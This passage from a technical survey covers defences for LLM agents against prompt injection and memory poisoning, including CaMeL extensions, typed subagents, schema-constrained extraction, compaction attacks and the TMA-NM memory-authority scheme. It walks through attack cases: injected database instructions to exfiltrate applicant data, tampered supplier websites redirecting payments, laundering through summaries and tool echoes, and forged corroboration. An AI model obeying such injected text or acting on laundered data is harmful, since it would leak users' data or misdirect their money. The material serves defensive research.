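Peters-Gill and colleagues set up an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL planner. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated that request as coming from its user. That planner read the injected instruction in the request and added an email to its plan. They call this boundary laundering.

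They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call a tool and use the result in a later call. A parent can pass the untrusted result down to a child. If only the child has the untrusted tool, the parent can receive the result and send it back as a new request.

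Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits a request to another agent into two parts. The message contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The variables contain data, which the planner can use by name but can't see. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their capabilities when passed to the other agent.

To test this, they adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that beat the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than real immunity. They ran CaMeL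 without any policies on values, so the tests measure plan hijacking and provide little evidence about false account numbers.

The proof that multi-CaMeL is secure covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Securing agents that share a memory store remains an open problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest keeping instructions and data apart in every channel that can affect another agent's plan. For a shared memory store, that would mean passing the Acme note to the later planner as a variable, never as part of its instructions.

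### Checking a plan before it runs

Since CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any tool runs, other software can inspect the program before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. It marks each point with the tool that runs there and the labels of the tool's arguments. A model checker then explores every possible path through the map to test it against the security rules.

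In one example, the plan reads messages from a Slack channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address and sends a message to it. A rule requires the recipient of a direct message to be trusted. Because the address would come from the quarantined model, CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the agent reads anything. It then reports the failing path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. For the purchasing agent, a rule could require the user's approval before any payment to an account taken from a note. If the plan lacked this approval step, the check would detect that before the agent opened the note.

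Some labels don't exist until the tools run, so a plan can't always be fully checked in advance. CaMeLoT treats uncertain labels as untrusted and simplifies loops, so it can reject safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo tools. The others depend on facts such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them as the program runs.

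CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test, it caught all seven unsafe plans for a security team, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers wrote those rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't show how often such plans occur.

### Subagents that keep their tools

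A quarantined model can't look anything up, so the planner has to anticipate everything it will need. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) relaxes this restriction. In its system, ELBA, agents write programs in Haskell, a language whose types describe both the values a program produces and the outside effects it may have, such as writing to a file. ELBA checks the types before running a program. If the check fails, it sends the error to the model, which tries again.

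Types can enforce where a value came from. The researchers built a literature-search agent that may write only bibliography entries from the database DBLP. Only the function that fetches an entry can produce a value of type "Trusted Bib", and the function that writes to the file accepts no other type. The agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. A firm could do the same with payments by creating a type for account numbers that only a database of signed contracts can produce. The payment tool would then reject an account number from Acme's website because it has the wrong type.

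ELBA controls information flow with an existing Haskell library, LIO, which keeps a current label for each running computation and lowers its trust level as the computation reads untrusted data, much like Biba's low-water mark rule. The planner can start a subagent in a separate computation, so when the subagent reads an untrusted page, its own label changes but the planner's does not. The subagent can still use tools after that, because LIO checks each operation against its current label. It returns a labelled value that the planner can pass to a tool without reading its contents.

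Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack suite. The newer models resisted every standard attack even without policies, so the researchers simulated a hijacked subagent. Whenever a subagent received data containing the benchmark's attack text, they removed its original task and prompted it with only that data. With policies on, ELBA stopped the attacker in all 735 runs for each of four models, although the agents completed fewer of the users' tasks. Without policies, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The simulation is a more demanding test than checking whether a model falls for a particular injection, because the subagent is already hijacked.

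In the Acme case, a subagent could read the website, search older notes for previous account numbers and save what it found, if the store accepts untrusted entries. The notes would be labeled U, as under FIDES. But the subagent decides what to save after reading the page, so a malicious page could make it fill the store with false notes about other suppliers. Under FIDES, the planner decides which notes to save without seeing the page.

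## When can a value extracted from untrusted text be trusted?

FIDES lets its planner read a true-or-false answer taken from untrusted emails, because an answer that short is unlikely to carry an injection. Agents also need values such as delivery dates, invoice categories and Acme's account number from outside text, and the same reasoning doesn't apply to all of them.

### Fixing the form of the answer

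In schema-constrained extraction, the application gives the quarantined model the untrusted text, a question and a schema that formally defines the permitted answers. The schema might allow only true or false, one item from a list, or a date in a set format.

The application enforces the schema during decoding, when the model produces its answer piece by piece. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software chooses only from the pieces that fit the schema. If the schema allows only "true" and "false", the model can't output a paragraph, even if an email contains instructions to write one. Engineers call this constrained decoding or structured output, and many systems already use it to make models produce well-formed tool calls.

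Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer but not its accuracy. If the schema requires a date, the model will give one even when the email contains none. *SPA* therefore instructs its quarantined model to return an explicit failure value, if the schema has one, when it can't answer from the text. If the schema includes a free-text field, an attacker's paragraph can also pass through it.

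### Labels that record a type

FIDES adds the form of the answer to the trust label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Here "bool" means true or false, "enum" means one item from a fixed list, and "string" means any text. A label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is a type. To combine two labels, the system joins each part separately:

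(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Leaving confidentiality aside, a yes/no answer extracted from an untrusted email has the label (U, bool), while a summary of the same email has the label (U, string). A policy can then let the yes/no answer influence a consequential action but not the summary.

The exception works only if the user's request starts at the bottom of the type order, even though it is a string. Otherwise, the first yes/no answer the planner read would give the context the label (U, string), and the exception would never apply. The type in a context's label must therefore describe the untrusted data that has entered the context, not the form of all its messages.

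The join also doesn't track how many values a planner has read. Since bool ⊔ bool = bool, a planner that has read a hundred yes/no answers has the same label as one that has read a single answer.

### Counting bits

Information theory gives a limit on how much an answer can carry. If an answer can take N different values, its capacity in bits is

C = log₂ N

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program's output can't reveal more about its secret input than the uncertainty in the output itself, which is greatest when all N possible outputs are equally likely. The same limit applies to an attacker's influence if we treat the untrusted text as the input and the extracted value as the output.

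| Permitted answer | Number of values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A date within one year | 365 | about 8.5 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | about 33 bits |
| 20 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet | 64²⁰ | 120 bits |

Capacities add up over repeated queries. A series of k answers with N possible values each has Nᵏ combinations, so its total capacity is k × log₂ N bits. Thirty-four yes/no answers are enough to specify any ten-digit account number, and 120 such answers can carry as much as the 20 characters in the table. An agent could reach these totals by asking a series of small questions about one web page, with every answer labeled (U, bool).

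*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a related problem with secrets in CaMeL. CaMeL's policy check can block or allow a plan depending on secret data, so the outcome reveals one bit of the secret. The loop that retries failed plans runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can recover the whole secret one bit at a time.

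### What a short answer can still do

It is hard to smuggle instructions into an answer with a small capacity. If the developer wrote all the permitted answers, no sentence written by the attacker can reach the planner, however easily the quarantined model is fooled. But capacity doesn't measure how much damage a wrong answer can do.

A schema doesn't stop a tampered website from redirecting the payment meant for Acme. If real account numbers have ten digits, the attacker's number will too, so it fits the schema. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, far less than the 20 characters in the table, but that is all the attacker needs. A stricter format wouldn't help, because the attacker's account is also real. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that models often accept an attacker's false data as genuine.

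An attacker who controls one bit of an extracted value can sometimes trigger a payment. If the user asks the agent to pay Acme once the goods have arrived, and the agent checks this by reading emails, a forged delivery notice can change the answer from no to yes. With three bits, an attacker can choose which of eight people receives the payroll file.

An agent that resists injected instructions can still extract a false value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an agent as secure if it leaks nothing that a reference agent wouldn't. The reference agent runs the same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted content. If we apply this comparison to the supplier's website, the reference agent would also extract the false account number, because its plan is to extract whatever number is there.

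One of Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo runs shows how a single number can trigger an action. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not the untrusted subject lines. The planner judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without breaking any policy. If an application also treats the amounts of incoming payments as trusted, a stranger could trigger the change by sending the user an unusual sum.

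### Experiments with restricted answers

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it. So although no injections succeeded with policy checks on, the tests didn't cover the yes/no exception. Garby and colleagues also object that the exception is hard to audit, because someone examining a run can't tell a harmless exception from a real leak.

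*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the dual-model pattern in which the acting model, called the privileged agent, could read integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Free text stayed in hidden variables.

They built three agents on this principle:

- The shopping agent's quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
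- The calendar agent's quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns a list of suggested meeting times, chosen from fixed slots.
- The bug-fixing agent's quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category from a list of about 50, the likely scope of the fix, and the relevant code by file number and line number. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses this to write three plans. A judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan, and the privileged agent then writes the fix.

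The attacks hid instructions in the untrusted text. The shopping agent read a review with an instruction to leave the product's page, the calendar agent received a meeting partner's request for the user's whole calendar, and the bug-fixing agent read a bug report containing a request for an extra file. The researchers ran each of 500 shopping requests five times, and also tested 100 email threads and 180 bug reports from real software projects. The shopping and calendar agents used GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agent used GPT-5.2.

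| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents performed no worse, but the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair but don't fit into a list of categories and line numbers. They also needed considerable testing to find a schema that worked for this agent.

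The zeros show only that the hidden instructions never reached a model that could carry them out. The extracted values could still be wrong, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from the attacks they defend against. A fake reviewer could try to make the quarantined model return a score of 0. Taking the median limits the effect of one such review, but someone who writes more than half of the reviews controls the median. A false bug report could identify a working security check as the faulty code.

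The calendar agent also creates a note. The meeting description passes through a hidden variable into the calendar event, which puts an outsider's text in the user's own calendar. The next agent that opens the event will read that text unless its application hides it, and the application needs the U label to do so.

Some designs use structured output but still allow free text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested one such design with 649 malicious emails that had all succeeded against an email assistant running GPT-5 mini. A reader agent turns each email into a record with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. An actor agent, which can send email, sees only the record.

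| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent, free text | 649 |
| One agent, structured record | 92 (14.18%) |
| Separate reader and actor, free text | 2 (0.31%) |
| Separate reader and actor, structured record | 0 |

Most of the protection came from separating the agents. The record's fields accepted any text, and material from the injections appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. The actor didn't follow it, but Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary. They had also chosen the 649 emails because each had already succeeded once against the undefended agent, so some might have failed by chance on a second run, even without a defense.

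### When an endorsement is sound

Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit operation in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In their example, an agent replies to an email and uses the email's category as the subject line. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, but the category comes from a quarantined model that read the email. The program therefore maps the model's answer to one of a few fixed categories and endorses the result. The sender can influence which category appears but can't put their own text in the subject line.

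The developer has to set the list of options before the agent reads the untrusted text. If the planner builds the list from a page, an attacker can write one of the options. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent avoids this problem for file names. The application numbers the files in the repository before the run, the quarantined model returns a number, and the application looks up the name.

The decision to endorse also has to come from a trusted context. In LLMbda, an endorsed value still takes on the label of the program's current position. If an untrusted email determined whether the program reached the endorsement, the value remains untrusted. Garby and colleagues also prove, with a machine-checked proof, that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets into public outputs, because it changes only integrity and leaves confidentiality labels alone. (The proof doesn't cover what someone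 can learn from whether a program finishes.)

Randori, a test agent, writes its whole plan, including any endorsements, before it sees outside data. It first practises on an artificial copy of the environment to correct errors in its code without reading anything untrusted. On AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks, the model Qwen3.7-plus completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without, while MiMo-v2.5 completed 31 and 26. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so these gains could be due to chance.

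In Garby and colleagues' 1,296 runs under attack with endorsement available, only two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that an injected instruction rarely takes over the plan, but weaker evidence about false values. In their example of a task that needs endorsement, the agent must find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send the friend $50. A plan can endorse that account number in advance, and the agent will then pay whatever account the website lists.

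For payments, every value that the schema permits must be acceptable, so a schema that permits any ten digits fails. Whether a schema is strict enough also depends on how the value will be used. A list of eight invoice categories may be fine for filing but not for deciding which invoices to pay without approval. An endorsement should therefore apply to a particular use.

Repeated queries need a separate limit, because the type lattice doesn't count them. The application could keep a running total of the bits each source has contributed and stop accepting answers from a source once its total exceeds a set amount. It would need to count failed attempts too, and to treat several web pages as one source if the same person may control them all.

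When a schema can't exclude harmful values, the application can compare the value with trusted records. For example, the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats a target, such as a payee, as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. It blocks the call if the target is also outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. The check adds 0.16 milliseconds to each call.

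*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines an AgentDojo attack in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees blocks that payment, but it doesn't stop the agent from following an injected instruction to pay a listed company twice. The application also has to check the amount and whether the firm has already paid the invoice.

For Acme, the purchasing agent could do the following:

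1. Before opening the website, the application loads Acme's approved accounts from signed contracts and numbers them.
2. The quarantined model reads the site and returns the number of the matching account, or "none". With three approved accounts, this answer carries 2 bits.
3. If the answer is one of the three, the application takes the account number from the contract, not from the website.
4. Before paying, it checks the amount against the purchase order and confirms that the invoice is unpaid.

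A tampered website can now make the agent pick any of Acme's own accounts, or stop, but it can't add a new one. If Acme really has moved to account 4417, the answer is "none" and the agent has to ask the user, who can check the number by phoning a known contact at Acme. That is much easier than checking a whole web page for hidden instructions.

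## Do labels survive paraphrase?

Schemas work for values that fit a short form, but agents mostly write prose in their own words. When a model rewords a page, it keeps the claims but drops the signs of where they came from. A label therefore survives paraphrase only if the application stores it outside the text and copies it to everything the model derives from that text.

### Why string matching fails

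Suppose Acme's website reads "We have changed banks. Please send all remittances to 4417 from 1 May." and the agent's note reads "Acme now takes payments at account 4417". The two texts have almost no wording in common except the number 4417.

An application could try to track taint by searching each tool argument for text that appeared in an untrusted source. Here the search would find 4417 on the page and stop the payment. But if the page writes the number out in words, the model may still put 4417 in the note, and the search finds nothing. Many claims contain no distinctive string at all. "Purchase orders are optional for existing customers" can become "Don't hold Acme's invoices for a missing PO", and a search for shared text won't connect them. Matching can also raise false alarms, since 4417 might be an order number in one of the user's own emails. (*Ghost in the Agent* tracks taint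 by meaning, but its confidence scores are estimates.)

The problem gets worse once the session ends, because the application no longer has the page to compare with the note. When the agent later requests a payment to 4417, a search finds the number only in the agent's own store. Unless the application recorded the note's origin when the agent saved it, nothing in the system links the note to a web page.

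*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested whether a filter could identify the source of outside content after models had summarised it into memories. The filter looked for cues about where each memory came from, but the summaries had already lost them, so it made no difference. When Llama 3 8B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded in every case with and without the filter. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they succeeded 86.7% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 malicious cases.

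A memory can also lose its source without causing immediate harm. In a set of tasks derived from AgentDojo, only 8.3% of attacks led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or as an established workflow. A test that counts only harmful actions would miss most of these cases.

### What a check can learn from text

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit on any check that sees text without knowing who wrote which part. Let P_L be the distribution of everything the check reads when a legitimate source wrote a record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the check admits the record's value in each case. Then

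p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any test could find between the two distributions. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when a test can always tell them apart. If the distance is 0.1 and a check admits 95% of legitimate records, it must admit at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker's record looks exactly like a legitimate one, the check admits both equally often.

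The supplier note reads the same whether or not its claim is genuine, so even a more capable model can't tell from the text alone. Injected instructions are easier to catch because legitimate records rarely address the model and tell it what to do.

Fei and colleagues found this difference between instructions and plain data in compaction, where an agent nearing its context limit has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. When the attacker had written an instruction, two recent OpenAI models flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. The same models usually kept an account number without any flag when the attacker had written it as plain data.

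Their test closest to the Acme case concerns rent. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says, and the attacker's notice lists a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The researchers used Progent, which derives the permitted tool calls from the user's request, but gave it the compaction summary instead of that request. Progent then permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the policy. When Progent read only the user's messages, it never permitted that payment.

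In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the application inserted the summary as a user message. A check that trusts user messages will therefore trust whatever the summary repeats.

### Three laundering routes

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the fullest treatment of laundering in stored memory. He considers an attacker who can put content where the agent will read it, but can't forge the system's own records or impersonate the user. He identifies three routes by which that content can gain authority:

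- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites the content as its own note. The supplier note takes this route.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** The agent passes untrusted content to a trusted tool, and the tool returns it. If the purchasing agent saved Acme's new account in the firm's accounting system and read it back later, the number would arrive from a trusted tool.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several items that appear to agree. Three web pages listing account 4417 may look like confirmation, but one person could have written all of them.

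These routes defeat different defences. A content filter has trouble with all three because each item looks harmless. A lineage system, which records what each memory was derived from, can recognise that three planted pages are untrusted. But it can lose the link between a page and the agent's summary, or record the echoed number as coming from the trusted tool. (*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs such records.)

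### Malleability and the three theorems

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise the authority it gives an item without genuine consent. He orders authority as untrusted < agent < trusted, with trusted at the top as in Biba's scheme. A defence D assigns one of these levels to each memory item x. It is malleable if some sequence τ of laundering steps gives

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A defence is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every item x and every such sequence τ. A paraphrase may therefore lower an item's authority or leave it unchanged, but must never raise it.

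He then models memory as a small system in which an attacker can write an item, paraphrase it and try to make the agent act on it. The security condition is that no item of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action unless enough independent trusted parties confirm it or the user freshly approves the action. A program called a model checker explores every reachable state. It gives three results:

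1. Any gate that decides from content, or from a derivation link that the content can change, is malleable and lets an attack through. The checker's counterexample is to write an untrusted item, paraphrase it and act.
2. If the construction doesn't record origin at the time of writing, an attack gets through.
3. If authority depends on the recorded origin, and only independent confirmation or fresh user approval can raise it, all 3,270 reachable states are safe.

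The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. To go beyond this size, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The checker confirmed that steps preserve the condition from every state that satisfies it, including unreachable ones. Louck argues by hand that this extends to any number of items and sessions, and leaves a fully mechanised proof for future work.

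The theorems prove less than the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest. The second shows that this construction fails without origin binding, but doesn't rule out secure designs that lack it. In the third, the security condition is a precondition of the step that lets the agent act, so that step can't violate it. The checker confirms that the other steps don't bypass the gate. Neither theorem shows that real software can determine an item's origin correctly, which is the harder part with language models.

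### How TMA-NM handles the note

Louck's construction is called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). When the agent stores an item, a monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, sets the item's authority regardless of its wording. Untrusted outside content gets the class "none", so it can't support a consequential action. The agent's own notes get "inform", and items from the user or a trusted tool get "act".

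Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. When the agent summarises Acme's website, the summary is labelled "none" instead of the "inform" its notes normally get. The monitor can't track data inside most tools, so it gives a tool's output the lowest trust level among its inputs. This closes the echo route, because an untrusted account number entered into the accounting system is still untrusted when it comes out.

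When the agent asks to pay Acme, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It reads the value that matters for security, here the payee's account.
2. It looks for untrusted items among the retrieved memories that support this value. If it finds none, it allows the payment.
3. If it finds some, it counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. With at least two, it allows the payment.
4. Otherwise it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, it uses up the authorisation and allows the payment.
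5. If there is none, it refuses.

The supplier note reaches step 3. If the firm's supplier registry and the bank both list 4417 as Acme's account, the payment goes ahead. If neither does, the user has to approve it. The approval is a single-use token that covers the tool, the account, the amount and the time. If anyone changes the account between the approval and the payment, the token no longer matches.

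Corroboration can therefore justify endorsement, but only when the sources are independent. Louck requires separate cryptographic identities, separate administrative control and no shared data source, so two services from the same vendor count as one. This resembles quorum replication, in which several computers must agree on a result before anyone relies on it. *Applying consensus and replication securely with FLAQR* (Mondal, Algehed and Arden, 2022) builds such agreement into a programming language with formal integrity guarantees. Hosts in a quorum repeat the same operation, though, while a registry and a bank may agree only because both copied Acme's account from the same false email.

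The rule about tool inputs makes confirmation awkward. If the agent asks the bank whether 4417 belongs to Acme, the request contains an untrusted input, so under a literal reading of the rule the bank's reply would be untrusted too. The agent would instead need to ask for Acme's account, using the supplier name from the user's request, and compare the answer with the note.

The construction also depends on knowing what each note was derived from. If the agent read Acme's website before saving the Mill Lane address, the monitor has to either taint the address, as basic FIDES would, or work out whether the website influenced it. Louck acknowledges that a deployment would need to track individual values through the agent, and that one of his supporting studies used a text-based substitute that an attacker could evade. TMA-NM therefore preserves a label through paraphrase once the system knows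 which sources the paraphrase used, but it doesn't identify those sources.

### Nonmalleable information flow

The term "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) applied the idea to IFC. Real systems have to make exceptions to strict label rules by declassifying data, which lowers its confidentiality, and by endorsing it. An attacker may be able to exploit either exception.

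Robust declassification deals with the first. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) describes it informally as the requirement that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Cecchetti and colleagues added transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse information only if its authors could read it.

A sealed-bid auction shows why it matters who could read the data. Alice submits a secret bid, and Bob, who can't read it, submits a bid that the system computes as Alice's plus one. If the auctioneer then endorses Bob's bid as a genuine offer, Bob wins without learning what Alice offered. Transparent endorsement forbids this because Bob's bid contains information that he couldn't have read.

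TMA-NM matches this theory only loosely, although Louck describes it as a direct instance. His transparent endorsement depends on whether the party vouching for a value is trusted, whereas the original depends on whether the value's author could have read it. His robust declassification prevents untrusted data from raising its own authority, whereas the original concerns the release of secrets. In their formal condition, Cecchetti and colleagues compare four runs of a program, combining two secret inputs with two attacker inputs, while Louck compares an item's authority before and after laundering. Their proofs therefore don't automatically apply to his system.

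The closest match is the requirement that a trusted context decide on each endorsement. In TMA-NM, the monitor makes that decision from its own records, and the agent that has read the untrusted page cannot make it.

A purchasing agent could run into the auction problem if a supplier's quotation gives its price as "1% below the lowest other offer" and the agent works out the figure from confidential bids. If the user finds the price plausible and approves it, TMA-NM would treat the approval as valid, because its authority levels don't record who could read the data used to calculate the price.

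### The benchmark

Louck tested five defence rules on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios cover 12 fields, such as finance, travel and healthcare, and involve actions such as paying, changing a setting or sending data. An attack counts as successful only if the harmful action goes through.

| Rule | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when corroborated | Legitimate actions allowed without corroboration or approval |
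|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capabilities or IFC within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column measures caution on legitimate requests that rely on an untrusted source. TMA-NM always asks the user about these requests.

Louck did not run CaMeL or FIDES, and the single-session row stands for systems like them. According to the paper's appendix, the rule for that row assumes that stored memory is clean and allows whatever the agent retrieves, so its figures match those of the undefended agent. But FIDES labels notes when the agent saves them, so the supplier note would still be untrusted in the later session if the store kept its label. *MemLineage* also describes FIDES as lacking durable labels in memory, so the concern about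 storage is fair. The 68% therefore measures what happens when an agent loses its labels between sessions.

The lineage row has a similar explanation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tool echoes and 61% through false corroboration. The lineage rule blocks only false corroboration, so the row shows 47%, the average of 74, 68 and 0. Louck gives the rule perfect derivation records but assumes that paraphrasing breaks the link and that the system then treats the item as trusted. A lineage system that kept the link after paraphrasing would do better.

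The content rule allows an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if two items agree. Louck offers it as a stand-in for SuperLocalMemory, although that system also scores the agent that wrote each memory. The table therefore compares general approaches, and the models affect the results only through whether they attempt the harmful action. TMA-NM's rule largely guaranteed its zero in advance, because the monitor knew the true origin of every item. The experiment confirms that models often attempt these actions after laundering and that TMA-NM's rule need not block corroborated requests.

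TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each of the four attack routes, including direct attacks. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0% to 2%. That interval reflects chance variation within Louck's scenarios and doesn't cover kinds of attack he didn't include.

#### Tuning the judge and the lineage rule

A better content filter might have outperformed the simple rule in the table. Louck tested this by having a model score each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varying the blocking threshold. The test used three models, 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate requests.

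| Blocking threshold | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering attacks that succeeded | 0% | 3.7% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Legitimate requests allowed | 0% | 33.3% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |

No threshold stopped every attack while allowing the legitimate requests. This is consistent with the limit that Fei and colleagues proved, but the sample had only 27 legitimate requests, and a different judge might do better.

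Louck also made the lineage rule stricter, so that it denied an action whenever it couldn't establish the source. Attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through tool echoes stayed at 74% because the trusted tool made the false value appear to have a valid source. The strict rule also blocked every legitimate request with an unclear source. Copying the taint of a tool's inputs to its output would block the echo attacks, and Louck argues that a lineage system that did this would be a form of TMA-NM.

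#### Removing parts of the construction

A further study used direct, disguised and forged-confirmation attacks on the same eight models. TMA-NM stopped all 4,032 attempts and completed 96% of the ordinary tasks, the same as the undefended agent. Louck then removed one mechanism at a time:

- Without origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, between 22% and 44% of the time depending on the type.
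- Without the step that raises authority after corroboration, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 77% of tasks. The losses were cases that needed outside information and had adequate confirmation.
- Without the log of decisions, neither figure changed. The log helps people audit decisions afterwards.

The fall from 96% to 77% depends on how many tasks in the benchmark need outside information and how many have two trusted sources to confirm it. Louck doesn't know how often two such sources exist in practice. A small firm may have only a supplier list, and then every change of bank account would need the user's approval. Approval is a reasonable requirement for payments, but less so for routine changes to settings.

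#### Mem0 and other tests

Mem0 is a memory product that uses a model to extract facts when it stores text, and may merge or rewrite entries. Louck placed his monitor around it and kept the labels and confirmations in the monitor's own record. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without the monitor and in none with it. With or without the monitor, 95 of 96 legitimate actions were allowed. This test is better evidence than the main benchmark for storing labels outside the text, because Mem0 actually rewrites its contents. But it used only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

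He also ran agents through several rounds of tool calls. Attacks succeeded in 61.7% of runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. He reproduced four published memory attacks by other researchers, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence. TMA-NM stopped all 1,152 attempts. He adapted these attacks to his own test system, so an independent replication would still be valuable. The study is a preprint by one author, who wrote both the scenarios and the defence. He has released the code, data and formal models for others to check.

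### Remaining gaps

Like FIDES, TMA-NM relies on the application to label each channel correctly. If a supplier registry were hacked but kept its trusted label, false data from it would also be labeled trusted.

Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the harm from one compromised tool. In his test, one compromised source couldn't get an untrusted value approved, but two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. Raising the threshold to three sources stopped those attacks. However, if the false account comes directly from the compromised registry, with no untrusted memory supporting it, the monitor allows the payment at step 2 without checking for a second source. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

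The same step would allow an account number that the agent made up in a clean session, because no untrusted item supports it. The agent's own notes have the class "inform", but the published procedure checks only for untrusted items.

TMA-NM also leaves biased answers possible, because it guards actions and not replies to the user. A person may still act on a false account number in a reply. Louck proposes showing the source alongside such answers, but found that untrusted memories often biased them under every defence, including his own.

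Fei and colleagues identify another gap, in handling the user's own messages. Suppose the user says "pay Acme at 4417" and then "cancel that". Both messages came from the user, but a system that passes on only the first will make the payment. In their tests, a check that verified each message's origin accepted old messages that an attacker had replayed. A check that also verified the messages' order, but not that the list was complete, accepted a list without the cancellation in all 76 trials. They tested their own simplified designs, not TMA-NM, whose single-use tokens prevent an approval from being used twice. An approval that the user cancels before the agent uses it could still be a problem.

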